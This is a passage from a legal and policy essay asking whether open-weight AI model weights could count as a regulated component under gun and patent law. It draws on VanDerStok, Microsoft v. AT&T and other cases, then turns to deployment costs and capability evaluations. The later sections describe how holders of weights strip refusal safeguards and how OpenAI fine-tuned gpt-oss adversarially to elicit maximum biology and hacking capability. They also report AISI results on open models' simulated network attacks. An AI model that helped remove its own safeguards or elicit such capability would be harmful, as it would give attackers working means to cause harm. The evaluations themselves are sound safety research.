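He also disagreed about the kit itself. Dictionaries of the 1960s defined a weapon as something to fight with, and he argued that nobody can fight with a box of unfinished parts. Judges presume that Congress writes laws more carefully than people talk about tables and novels. In his view, Congress had to mention starter guns because they are not weapons in the ordinary sense, so the word should not be stretched to other things that Congress had not mentioned.

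This is a fair point about starter guns, since drafters often list an item because they doubt that the general word covers it. It works less well for the Polymer80 kit. Thomas accepted that a disassembled rifle is a weapon, but said it differs from the kit because it usually has a working frame. A novice could finish Polymer80's frame within minutes, so that difference is a weak reason to treat only the rifle as a weapon.

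Thomas would also have applied the rule of lenity, as he and Scalia had in 1992. Gorsuch answered that lenity has no role when a statute's text, context and structure settle its meaning. The two decisions conflict less than this exchange suggests. The law was unclear in *Thompson/Center* because the buyer could make either of two guns, one of them legal, while the Polymer80 kit made a pistol that the Gun Control Act plainly covered. Souter had also worried about punishing people who did not know they were breaking the law, and most of the duties at issue in *VanDerStok* include some protection for such people.

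Justice Kavanaugh agreed with the majority but admitted in his concurrence that the line between covered and uncovered kits "is not entirely clear", and that an honest seller might have real difficulty finding it. He explained that the licensing, record-keeping and serial-number rules protect such a seller because the government must prove that the seller acted "willfully", meaning that he knew his conduct was unlawful. For background checks, the government need only prove that the seller acted "knowingly", meaning that he knew the facts, so a seller who skipped the check in good faith could face prosecution. The government had told the Court that it would probably not charge such a person, and Kavanaugh added that such a defendant might have a constitutional argument about fair notice.

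Sotomayor was less worried. She wrote that gun companies have dealt with the Act for more than half a century and that a company unsure about a product can send it to ATF for a decision.

### How ATF decides what is "readily" done

The 2022 rule defines "readily" as a process that is "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", though not necessarily the fastest or easiest possible. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) sets out this definition and several of the eight factors that go with it.

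| Factor | What ATF considers | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long the work takes | 21 minutes for the Polymer80 kit, and under an hour for a starter gun |
| Ease | How difficult the work is | The large ready-made sections in *Drasen* are easier than a bag of loose parts |
| Expertise | What knowledge and skill a person needs | ATF's tester had never seen the Polymer80 kit |
| Equipment | What tools a person needs | Common tools point towards regulation, and specialised machinery points away |
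| Parts availability | Whether anything is missing, and how easily a person can get it | The shop next door in *Drasen* |
| Expense | How much it costs to finish the item | A cheap kit may still need a costly machine |
| Scope | How much the item itself has to change | A nearly finished frame needs less change than a plain block of metal |
| Feasibility | Whether the work would damage the item or make it malfunction | A part that usually breaks when someone tries to finish it |

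The rule sets no cut-off for any factor and no formula for combining them. A kit might take an afternoon to finish but need no skill, or it might take an expert machinist ten minutes, so ATF has to weigh the factors case by case, much as a jury does under the parts clause. NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, objects that this leaves the decision to ATF's subjective judgement and gives the public no fair notice of when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a regulated component.

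Under the rule, material does not count as a frame or receiver until it is clearly identifiable as an unfinished part of a weapon. A liquid polymer or an unformed block of metal therefore does not count, whatever its owner plans to do with it.

When ATF classifies an unfinished frame or receiver, it may consider the tools, templates, instructions and marketing that the seller supplies with it. Before 2022 it considered only the object itself. Thomas printed photographs of two unfinished receivers that were identical except that one came with a template and drill bits. ATF regarded only that one as a firearm. Thomas thought this must be wrong, because a template is never part of a receiver.

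Gorsuch left that dispute for a later case. ATF's approach makes sense if the goal is to measure how close the buyer is to having a gun, because a template can save a beginner a lot of work. It makes less sense if the law regulates the object itself. A similar test for model weights would face this problem immediately, because the software that runs the weights often comes from someone other than the developer who released them.

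### Why a frame counts and a trigger does not

The frame or receiver is the main structural part of a gun, to which the firing mechanism is attached. In general, handguns have frames and long guns have receivers. This part counts as a firearm in its own right, so a person who buys one from a shop normally needs a background check. ATF told the U.S. Supreme Court that the definition of a firearm does not allow it to regulate "standalone triggers, barrels, stocks, or magazines", even though a working gun needs a trigger and a barrel.

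The Federal Firearms Act of 1938 covered "any part or parts" of a gun, but Congress narrowed this in 1968 to the frame or receiver. Gorsuch presumed that Congress chose that part because of its special role in building a gun, and Thomas quoted that explanation with approval. Regulating the frame or receiver is also practical because a gun ordinarily has only one, so the government can keep track of guns without tracking every spare barrel. The 1968 Act also requires manufacturers and importers to put the serial number there.

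The harder question in *VanDerStok* was whether an unfinished frame is a frame. The words "may readily be converted" appear in the part of the definition about weapons but not in the part about frames and receivers. Thomas concluded that Congress had left them out on purpose, and he cited ATF, which had told a New York court the same thing in 2021.

Gorsuch replied that "frame" is an artifact noun too. He added that the Act requires serial numbers on the "frame or receiver" of some items, such as silencers, that have no finished or conventional one, so Congress must have used the phrase loosely. ATF had treated some unfinished frames as firearms for decades, and the plaintiffs' lawyer had told the Court that they had no "quarrel" with that practice. That concession damaged their case, which depended on the claim that only finished frames count.

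The plaintiffs warned that this reasoning might turn millions of rifle owners into criminals. The National Firearms Act also covers machine gun receivers, and the receiver of an AR-15, a very common semi-automatic rifle, can be converted into one. If an unfinished receiver already counts as a receiver, they argued, ATF might say that an AR-15 already counts as a machine gun. Gorsuch answered that the two Acts use different language for different problems, and that the government had disclaimed that reading. So a reading of "frame" in one statute does not automatically apply to another.

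Congress named the receiver in the gun definition, and the justices argued only about how finished it had to be. The definition does not cover parts that Congress did not name, even essential ones, when a shop sells them separately. So if model weights are like a receiver because they are the most important part of an AI system, that is a reason for Congress to pass a similar law, but it does not show that an existing law covers them.

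### Whether the 2022 rule still stands

The rule was still in place in late 2026, but a court had blocked its use against some people and the government was considering changes. President Trump ordered a review of the previous administration's gun regulations in February 2025. *ATF to Keep Biden Era Frames and Receivers Rule in Place* (2026), from the gun news site AmmoLand, reported in April that the government had told the plaintiffs' lawyers not to expect a replacement. The same month, AmmoLand published *DOJ Reverse Course Again on Frames & Receivers Rule, New Rewrite Coming* (2026). ATF listed the rule among those still under legal review and promised a proposal only if the review showed that changes were needed. It had already proposed replacing the rule's requirement that dealers keep their records indefinitely, according to the law firm Wiley's *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory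 Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction*.

The *VanDerStok* lawsuit went back to Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas. CAT Outdoors' *The Ghost Gun Rule Survived the Supreme Court* explains that the Supreme Court had decided only whether the Gun Control Act allowed the rule, which left the constitutional questions open. In August 2026, O'Connor held that the rule violated the Second Amendment and was unconstitutionally vague, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Federal court strikes down Biden-era ATF ghost gun restrictions*. He based the Second Amendment holding on the colonial tradition of making guns at home, according to Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge*. His vagueness holding goes much further than Kavanaugh's worry about the unclear line.

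TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) reports that O'Connor's order permanently stops ATF from enforcing the provisions against Defense Distributed, a company that sells unfinished frames, and against current or future members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ATF can apparently still enforce them against other sellers, though they could presumably gain protection by joining the foundation. The Supreme Court's reading of the Gun Control Act still binds the lower courts, so a kit like Polymer80's remains a firearm under the statute unless Congress changes the definition or a court finds the Constitution forbids applying it to such kits.

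## Can a digital file be a part?

The parts in the weapons cases were all physical objects, such as explosives, batteries, rifle barrels and plastic frames. A weights file is information, which words like "part" and "component" may not cover. The Supreme Court faced this problem in a patent case about Microsoft Windows.

### From shrimp machines to Windows

The patent rule at issue began with a dispute over a kit. US patent law generally does not apply to products made and sold abroad, so a company called Deepsouth sold foreign customers a patented shrimp-deveining machine as three boxes of parts, which they could assemble in less than an hour. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that Deepsouth had not infringed the patent, because the patent protected only the assembled machine. Congress responded in 1984 with section 271(f) of the Patent Act, under which a company can be liable for supplying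 the "components" of a patented invention from the United States for someone to combine abroad.

AT&T held a patent on a computer that encodes and compresses recorded speech. A computer with Windows installed infringed the patent, but neither Windows nor the computer did on its own. Microsoft sent foreign manufacturers a master version of Windows, on a disk or by encrypted transmission. The manufacturers copied the master and installed the copies on the computers they sold. AT&T sued, arguing that Microsoft was supplying components of the patented computer from the United States.

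The Court ruled seven to one for Microsoft in *Microsoft v. AT&T* (2007), which FindLaw reproduces. Justice Ginsburg's opinion distinguished software in the abstract, which she likened to the notes of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony, from a copy of the software, which she likened to the sheet music. Only a copy can be a component, because Section 271(f) covers components that can be combined with other components, and software cannot be installed or run until it is in a form that a computer can read. The opinion compared Windows in the abstract to a blueprint, which may explain exactly how to build a machine but is not part of it.

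AT&T argued that software differs from a blueprint because a blueprint is no longer needed once the device is built, while a computer keeps following the software's instructions for as long as it runs. Ginsburg answered that a computer can follow those instructions only if it has an actual copy of the software.

AT&T also suggested that copying software is too easy a step to decide the case. Ginsburg thought the step was essential, "easy or not". She wrote that a machine might produce tens of thousands of sprockets an hour, but that does not make the machine a component of every device that contains one of its sprockets. Congress could have covered "information, instructions, or tools from which those components readily may be generated", but it had not.

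She then concluded that Microsoft had not supplied the copies on the foreign computers, because those copies did not exist until the manufacturers made them. People can also copy keys from a master, and section 271(f) contains no instruction for judges to decide when copying is cheap and easy enough to count as supplying. AT&T complained that this left a loophole for software companies, and Ginsburg replied that Congress could close it.

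### Which side of the line a download falls on

A downloaded weights file is a copy in Ginsburg's sense. It is stored on a drive in a form a computer can read, and the user can combine it with running code and hardware. The abstract version of the weights would be the numbers apart from any recording of them, which nobody can download. Unlike Windows, the file is not a program, but that should not matter under her test, which depends on whether the thing can be combined with others to make the machine.

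Three of the seven justices in the majority had a stricter view. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Breyer, wrote that a component of a physical device must itself be physical and must remain part of the device. He did not regard the Windows disk as a component, because no piece of it ends up in the computer and the manufacturer can throw it away after installation. But he noted that installation records the program physically, in magnetic fields on the computer's hard drive. Weights on a user's drive are the same kind of physical record, so they could probably pass his test too.

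It is harder to say that the developer supplied that component. When a developer posts weights on a download site, the user's machine makes the copy that the user runs. The developer is in much the same position as Microsoft was when it sent out its master version, so on Ginsburg's reasoning, the user has a component that the developer did not supply.

Justice Stevens, the only dissenter, thought this unrealistic. He called the master disk "the functional equivalent of a warehouse of components" that Microsoft fully expected manufacturers to put into computers. That description fits an open-weight release well, since the developer publishes the weights for others to copy.

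This ruling also gives the developer fairly narrow protection. Ginsburg was interpreting the phrase "supplies from the United States", and she resolved any doubt by presuming that US patent law does not apply abroad. A law against distributing a file to people inside the country would raise neither issue. *Microsoft* therefore gives some support to calling a weights file a component, because Ginsburg relied on the ordinary meaning of the word, but it gives little guidance on whether a differently worded law could apply to the developer.

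The Patent Act also has a rule for components with more than one use. A company that exports a single component is liable under section 271(f)(2) only if the component is specially made or adapted for the patented invention and is not an ordinary article of commerce with substantial lawful uses. Stevens thought Windows met this test because its "sole intended use" was an infringing one, but an operating system has many uses. A general-purpose model would be at least as hard to fit under such a rule.

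### The etched card

A criminal case in Florida raised a similar problem under gun law. Kristopher Ervin sold the AutoKeyCard, a thin metal card etched with the outline of a device that converts a semi-automatic rifle into a machine gun. Matthew Hoover advertised it on his YouTube channel. In April 2023, a jury convicted both men of trafficking machine guns, according to AmmoLand's *Eleventh Circuit Hears Appeal in CRS Firearms AutoKeyCard Case*, which is sympathetic to the defendants.

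Ervin said he meant the card to start conversations about how ineffective gun laws are. *Matthew Hoover Free from Prison* (Crump, 2025) reports that ATF's examiner could not make a working device by following the etched lines, and that the government found no customer who had. Prosecutors argued that this did not matter because the men intended the card to work.

The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, heard the appeal on September 11, 2025. Much of the argument was about the words "combination of parts" in the machine-gun definition. Ervin's lawyer, Valerie Lennon, said that the card was a single part, not a combination. She added that it was at most a precursor to a part, and that the statute does not cover precursors or raw materials. The definition covers a single part only if it is designed and intended "solely and exclusively" for conversion.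 Hoover's lawyer, Matthew Larosiere, said it was ridiculous to treat a drawing as a machine gun.

The judges seemed unconvinced. Judge William Pryor told Lennon that "the jury thought otherwise", and he told Larosiere that an etching in metal is more than a drawing on paper. Judge Nancy Abudu agreed that the card was more than a drawing. She asked about *VanDerStok*, the Supreme Court's decision on gun kits, and Lennon replied that turning the card into a working device took far more work than finishing the plastic frame in one of those kits. The government's lawyer, Gregory Kehoe, compared the card to IKEA furniture, much as Justice Gorsuch had compared a gun kit to an IKEA table.

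Pryor asked both sides when a card becomes a combination of parts. Larosiere had no exact answer, though he said it would have to be more than a single card. Kehoe could not answer either, according to AmmoLand. This is a more serious problem for the government, because it was asking the court to uphold prison sentences for selling something it considered a combination of parts.

There was also a dispute about who had decided that the card was a machine gun. According to AmmoLand, the trial judge told the jury that it was one, which is hard to reconcile with Pryor's remark that the jury had decided the question.

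The appeals court had not ruled by early December 2025, when *Matthew Hoover Free from Prison* reported that Hoover was moving to a halfway house after serving nearly three years of a five-year sentence. Counsel Stack's list of the court's published opinions, *Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit*, includes none in the case between November 24, 2025 and January 21, 2026.

A ruling for the government would not necessarily help anyone who wants to treat files as parts. The buyer of an AutoKeyCard gets the outline and the metal, some of which would become the finished device, while someone who downloads a drawing of the same outline gets no metal. Pryor's contrast between an etched card and a paper drawing suggests that this difference mattered to him. A ruling for the defendants would make it very difficult to argue that a drawing alone is a combination of parts.

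### Laws written for gun files

Legislatures that wanted to control gun-making files wrote laws that cover the files directly, rather than relying on courts to read the word "part" broadly. New Jersey made distributing them a separate crime in 2018. Its law covers computer-aided design files and other digital instructions that someone can use to program a 3D printer to make a gun, a receiver, a magazine or a "firearm component". It bans giving these files to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed manufacturer. "Distribute" includes publishing a file online or sharing it for free, so the law applies to a person who posts a master file for others to copy. This definition avoids the problem AT&T had with the word "supplies".

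The New Jersey law distinguishes the file from the component a printer makes by following the file's instructions. That distinction would make little sense if the file were already a component under the state's gun laws.

California law allows the state attorney general and local government lawyers to bring civil suits against people who knowingly distribute "digital firearm manufacturing code" to people in California, with exceptions for recipients such as licensed manufacturers. The definition covers code for computer-controlled milling machines as well as 3D printers. People who publish gun files have challenged such state restrictions as violations of free speech.

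New laws like these suggest, but do not prove, that the old ones left files out. A state that already regulates gun parts would have had much less reason to write a detailed definition of a gun file if prosecutors could have called the file a part. But legislatures sometimes repeat themselves, or pass a specific law to remove doubt about a general one, and in *VanDerStok*, Gorsuch refused to draw a similar inference about gun kits.

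Neither law was written with AI in mind, and neither fits model weights. In New Jersey's text, "digital model" means a three-dimensional design for a printer. A general-purpose AI model might be able to help a user produce such a design, but its weights would not be the design, just as a drawing program is not one of the drawings people make with it.

### Bomb-making information

In 1999, Congress also created a separate offence for information about bombs. Section 842(p) of title 18 covers teaching or demonstrating how to make or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, and distributing information on the subject. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains that this is a crime when the person sharing the information either intends someone to use it for a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends to use it that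 way.

The offence applies online as well. The Congressional Research Service notes in an abridged version of the same report that courts in other contexts have read "distribution" to include email, and that members of Congress mainly discussed the internet when they considered the provision. It adds that a court might extend the ban to advice on where to get ingredients or how to escape afterwards, although the statute mentions only making and using the weapons. Prosecutors could probably charge such help as conspiracy or aiding and abetting anyway.

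Section 842(p) borrows its definition of a destructive device from existing law, so Congress was in effect working with the parts clause and could have added instructions to the definition. Instead, it kept the device and the information separate, and made the sharer's state of mind part of the crime of sharing information. Under the parts clause, the design of the parts can be enough on its own to make them a destructive device, but section 842(p) has no equivalent rule for instructions that are useful only for making a weapon. A person can publish a bomb manual without committing this offence if he neither intends a violent crime nor knows that a recipient is planning one.

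When the government can prove that state of mind, the maximum sentence is 20 years, according to the text of the law reproduced by TRAC. Possessing an unregistered destructive device under the National Firearms Act carries at most ten years. The difference makes some sense, since a person can be guilty of the possession offence without planning to hurt anybody.

An ordinary open-weight release would not meet section 842(p)'s requirements, even if a court accepted that weights are information about making weapons. The developer publishes for everyone and does not usually intend violence. Developers surely know that some unidentified users will misuse a popular model, but the second version of the offence requires knowing what the recipient intends. The section might apply to someone who chose a model for its information about explosives and sent it to a friend he knew was planning a bombing.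 He would then be guilty because he knew of his friend's plan, whether he had sent a model or a manual.

### Instructions and working files

These laws mostly concern files and documents that help someone make a thing. A person works from a manual, or a printer produces an object from a design. Other files run inside the finished machine. Stevens drew this distinction in his dissent in *Microsoft*, where he compared software to the roller that causes a player piano to produce sound, rather than to sheet music that tells a pianist what to do.

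Ginsburg did not deny that a copy of software could be like the roller. She objected that Windows works only as a copy that a computer can read, while the abstract code is more like music in a composer's head. Both justices could therefore have accepted the comparison for a file already on a computer.

A 3D-printer file complicates this distinction because it also causes a machine to do something, and the user does not have to understand the design. But once the gun is printed, it will still fire if the owner deletes the file. Whether a person has to carry out the instructions is therefore a separate question from whether the finished thing still depends on them.

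| Item | Who or what carries out the instructions? | Does the finished thing still need the item? |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb-making manual | A person | No |
| 3D-printer file for a gun part | A printer | No |
| Installed copy of Windows | The computer that contains it | Yes, whenever the computer runs Windows |
| Model weights on a user's machine | Running code and chips | Yes, for every output |

The AutoKeyCard is hard to place in the table because a person has to follow the etched outline, as with a manual, but the finished device would contain metal from the card.

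Model weights are closest to the installed copy of Windows. A user can't read them and learn how to build an AI system, and the system stops working if its owner deletes them after setup. In AT&T's terms, the weights are never exhausted the way a blueprint is once the builder has finished.

A capable model can explain how to do something dangerous, and the user may care only about the explanation, as with a manual. But the user gets that explanation only by running the weights with the rest of the AI system, which fits the view that the weights are a component. A law about weapon-making information might apply to what a model writes even if the weights themselves are a component.

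A component also has to be a component of something. Windows mattered in *Microsoft* because AT&T had a patent on the finished computer. Weights are similarly a component of an AI system, but that does not make them a component of a bomb. A user who asks the system for bomb-making advice gets text, and would still have to find the materials and build the device. If the user tells the system to break into a computer network, it can carry out the attack itself, using the weights at every step. A parts rule for weights would work most naturally for the network attack, and only if the law already regulated the finished AI system.

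## How much must be added to released weights to get a capable system?

Even if a weights file is a component of an AI system, whether a parts rule covers it also depends on how much work it takes to finish the system. For gun kits, ATF judges this by factors such as time, skill, equipment and cost, and the same factors can apply to the work of turning a published file into a working model.

Mistral Large 4 is a useful example because it is recent, very large and well documented. The French company Mistral released its weights on October 29, 2026, and lists 1.05 trillion parameters, which here means individual weights. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that the company trained it for about two months on 4,000 specialised chips, or nearly six million chip-hours. Anyone who downloads the weights avoids having to repeat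 that training, which would take about 80 years on eight chips.

### From the download to the first answer

The main version of the model uses one byte per parameter, so the file should be about 1.05 terabytes. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) puts it at 1.06 terabytes. Downloading it takes about 2.4 hours at one gigabit per second, or about a day on a home connection a tenth as fast.

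Getting the hardware is the most expensive step. Mistral Large 4 uses only about 49 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), but it may need different ones for the next token, so the computer has to keep all of them in fast memory. The weights therefore take up about a terabyte (the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter), and the computer needs more memory for the text it is working on.

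AI companies usually run such models on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 GPUs has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which barely holds the weights. According to Digital Matters, the guide for vLLM, a public program for running models, uses two of these servers, or 16 GPUs. One server with eight of the newer B300 GPUs has 2.1 terabytes, which is enough. In vLLM's guide to the model's smaller predecessor, *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, eight H200s were enough.

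Digital Matters calculates that a rented eight-GPU server would have to produce about 17,000 tokens a second, day and night, to match Mistral's price of $2.10 per million output tokens. This implies a rent of about $129 an hour, or roughly $3,100 a day.

A user can avoid the server by compressing the weights, which means storing each parameter less precisely. Mistral publishes a 610-gigabyte version and reports no loss of accuracy on the tests it lists. In its guide *Mistral Large 4*, Unsloth, a company that makes software for running models, offers a 233-gigabyte version that should fit on a desktop computer with 256 gigabytes of memory. Unsloth says this version keeps 91 per cent of the original's accuracy, but the figure measures how often the two versions agree on the most likely next token. A long task involves many thousands of tokens, so the figure doesn't show how often the compressed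 model would finish such a task.

Small models need much less hardware. NVIDIA lists a family of Mistral models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, the 8-billion model needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Hardware for mid-sized models is cheap to rent. Mills (2026), writing for a company that rents out GPUs, advertises one for a 24-billion-parameter model at $0.97 an hour in *Rent L40S for LFM2.5-24B-A2B*.

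| | 8-billion-parameter model, compressed | Mistral Large 4, heavily compressed | Mistral Large 4, main version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of weights | About 4 GB | 233 GB | 1.06 TB |
| Download at one gigabit per second | About 30 seconds | About 30 minutes | About 2.4 hours |
| Machine | Laptop | Desktop with 256 GB of memory | Server with eight B300 GPUs |
| Rent | None | None, if the user owns the desktop | About $129 an hour |

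Some open-weight models are larger still. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model would not fit on the B300 server. NVIDIA's *When One GPU Isn’t Enough* (2026) describes linking two powerful workstations to run another Chinese model, GLM-5.3.

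Getting the software that runs the model is the easiest step. Unsloth's download page for its compressed versions, *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF*, lists one command that installs a public program called llama.cpp and another that starts the model. Users can also find and download the model in Unsloth's desktop app. Loading a terabyte of weights into memory at five gigabytes a second would then take three or four minutes.

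Setup is harder on unusual hardware. In a forum thread, *Running Mistral Small 4 119B NVFP4 on NVIDIA DGX Spark (GB10)*, a user who had set up a 119-billion-parameter model on a small desktop machine described two manual workarounds. A newer package took about ten minutes to build but had its own bug. Someone used to running servers could handle these problems, but a beginner might give up.

With suitable hardware, a competent person could probably get the full Mistral Large 4 to answer a question in an afternoon, most of it spent waiting for the download. That is longer than the 21 minutes ATF's tester needed for a pistol kit, but it takes less work.

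Most users have no reason to run the model themselves. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, lists Mistral's prices for using the model on the company's computers as 70 cents per million tokens of input and $2.10 per million of output. For occasional use, that is much cheaper than renting a server. But people who want to avoid monitoring, including those a parts rule is meant to stop, have a reason to pay for their own hardware.

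### What agent software adds

At this point, the user has a chatbot. To let it browse the web or run commands, the user connects it to agent software. Unsloth's guide covers connections to web search and to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so the user doesn't have to write an agent.

A model can't do some tasks without agent software. However good its weights are, it can't break into a network unless some program carries out its commands. It is harder to say how much a model that already has basic tools gains from better software.

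The most detailed measurements come from OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, an open-weight model released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested the larger of its two versions on security contests, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. They gave the model a command line and a web browser, and blocked sites that contained the solutions.

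Giving the model a browser hardly helped. In 74 per cent of cases the model didn't try to browse, even after training with the browser, and browsing turned up useful information in only 4 per cent. The researchers then had the model propose several next commands at each step and choose the best, which produced only minor gains. They also trained it on another model's successful solutions. None of these additions improved its score by more than four percentage points.

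Repeated attempts would help more, but the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level problems. They thought a well-funded group could make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but that the number would deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

The browser was more useful in biology. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in their biology version to browsing and to the model no longer refusing questions. They do not separate the two effects, so the result does not show how much the browser alone added. Having several copies of the model answer each question and taking the most common answer made no difference.

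These results probably understate what good agent software can do. The researchers used simple tools, and they cite earlier studies in which software that tracked progress and passed subtasks to other agents improved performance. The model was also a poor agent by current standards, and it often misused its tools, wasted time on slow commands or stopped too early. A better model would presumably gain more from the same software. A user needs agent software to turn a model into an agent, but the 2025 evidence suggests that the quality of the weights mattered more than how refined the software was.

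### Further training and worst-case tests

The last step, fine-tuning the model for a particular job, is optional, but extra training can improve a model a lot. Between the preview of Mistral Large 4 and the release of its weights, Mistral gave it three more weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a command line, rose from 28 to 41 per cent. But an ordinary user doesn't have Mistral's data centres or the staff who built the model.

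Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out what a determined attacker could do with it. Its researchers played the role of someone with expertise in machine learning and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's training methods to make one version as capable as they could in biology and another in cybersecurity, and released neither.

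The comparison model was o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the attacker's version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. SecureBio, an outside non-profit, ran four more tests and found it about equal to o3 on average. It was also three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model that also had a browser.

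In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The attacker's version did slightly better on professional-level contests, but by less than the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every model failed completely unless it had hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. Both findings contributed to its decision to release the weights.

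Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the second reason. If every developer compares its model only with those already available, a series of small steps could lead to a dangerous model without any single release looking like a large change. They therefore recommend also considering a model's absolute risk.

The small gain in cybersecurity also matters for the comparison with kits, because it suggests that anyone who downloaded gpt-oss got nearly all the hacking ability that an expert with a large budget could have drawn out of it. The result was reassuring because that ability was modest in 2025. The same finding for a more capable model would be worrying, since users could get most of its hacking ability just by downloading it.

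### Safeguards that last

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can often remove these safeguards. Mistral reports that Mistral Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about hacking, but this figure applies only to the model as released.

One possible solution is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter used a list of suspicious terms and removed about 8 per cent of the documents from the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small AI model checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

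The filtered models did poorly on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous biological knowledge, but about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They still showed substantial resistance to learning the missing material after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. People had undone earlier kinds of safeguards in at most a few hundred steps.

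OpenAI had less success with filtering. It roughly halved the amount of biology in several of the datasets used to train gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI trained without this reduction. This is probably compatible with the result from O'Brien and colleagues, because they removed nearly everything they could identify, while halving a subject leaves plenty to learn from. Their models were also far smaller than gpt-oss, so it is uncertain how well strict filtering would work at the scale of Mistral Large 4.

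Filtering also did not stop the models from using dangerous information that someone supplied, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a further safeguard helped with this, but nothing they tested withstood an attacker who combined extra training with supplied information. Filtering is a little like leaving the batteries out of Kirkland's bomb, since its value depends on how easily the user can get the missing piece elsewhere. A search tool can find what is on the public web, but not knowledge that nobody has written down.

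Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. A developer can remove most writing about dangerous viruses and still have a good general model. Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, one of the main things people want these models for, so removing writing about hacking would probably reduce a model's usefulness much more.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap that Hedlin cited comes from tests of hacking skills that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap had been wider, at six to ten months, for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

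AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best closed models from four months earlier. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 computers, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, on this test.

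The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model that AISI tested. On the short tasks, V4-Pro was five months behind. In the network attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models even at release. So V4-Pro's gap on long tasks was wider than seven months.

AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that had shown unusually large improvements. The next test suggested that open-weight models had not yet caught up. In late July, shortly before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, AISI and its American counterpart published results for the model. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network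 attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11.

In a separate test on 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which was running its own code on the target. The best models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models.

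Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests that open-weight models lack reliability over long operations more than basic cybersecurity knowledge. That fits the network results, in which Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

This gap matters less to a parts rule than to the policy debate. Defenders can use it to estimate roughly how long they have before abilities now available only under a company's supervision become available without it. A parts rule would depend on what the finished article can do, however much better another product may be. One success in ten attempts is poor next to the best closed models, but a year earlier the attacker's version of gpt-oss that OpenAI made could not complete any of the company's simulated networks unaided. The improvement is hard to dismiss,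 although the scores are not directly comparable because the two sets of networks were different.

An attempt is also cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length run of the network attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker who can afford many failures may not care much about reliability, unless the failures alert the victim.

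### General capability and mass harm

A capable model is not necessarily able to cause mass harm, and none of the tests above measures that ability directly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, in biology and chemistry, models already outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory procedures and solving problems that arise in the lab.

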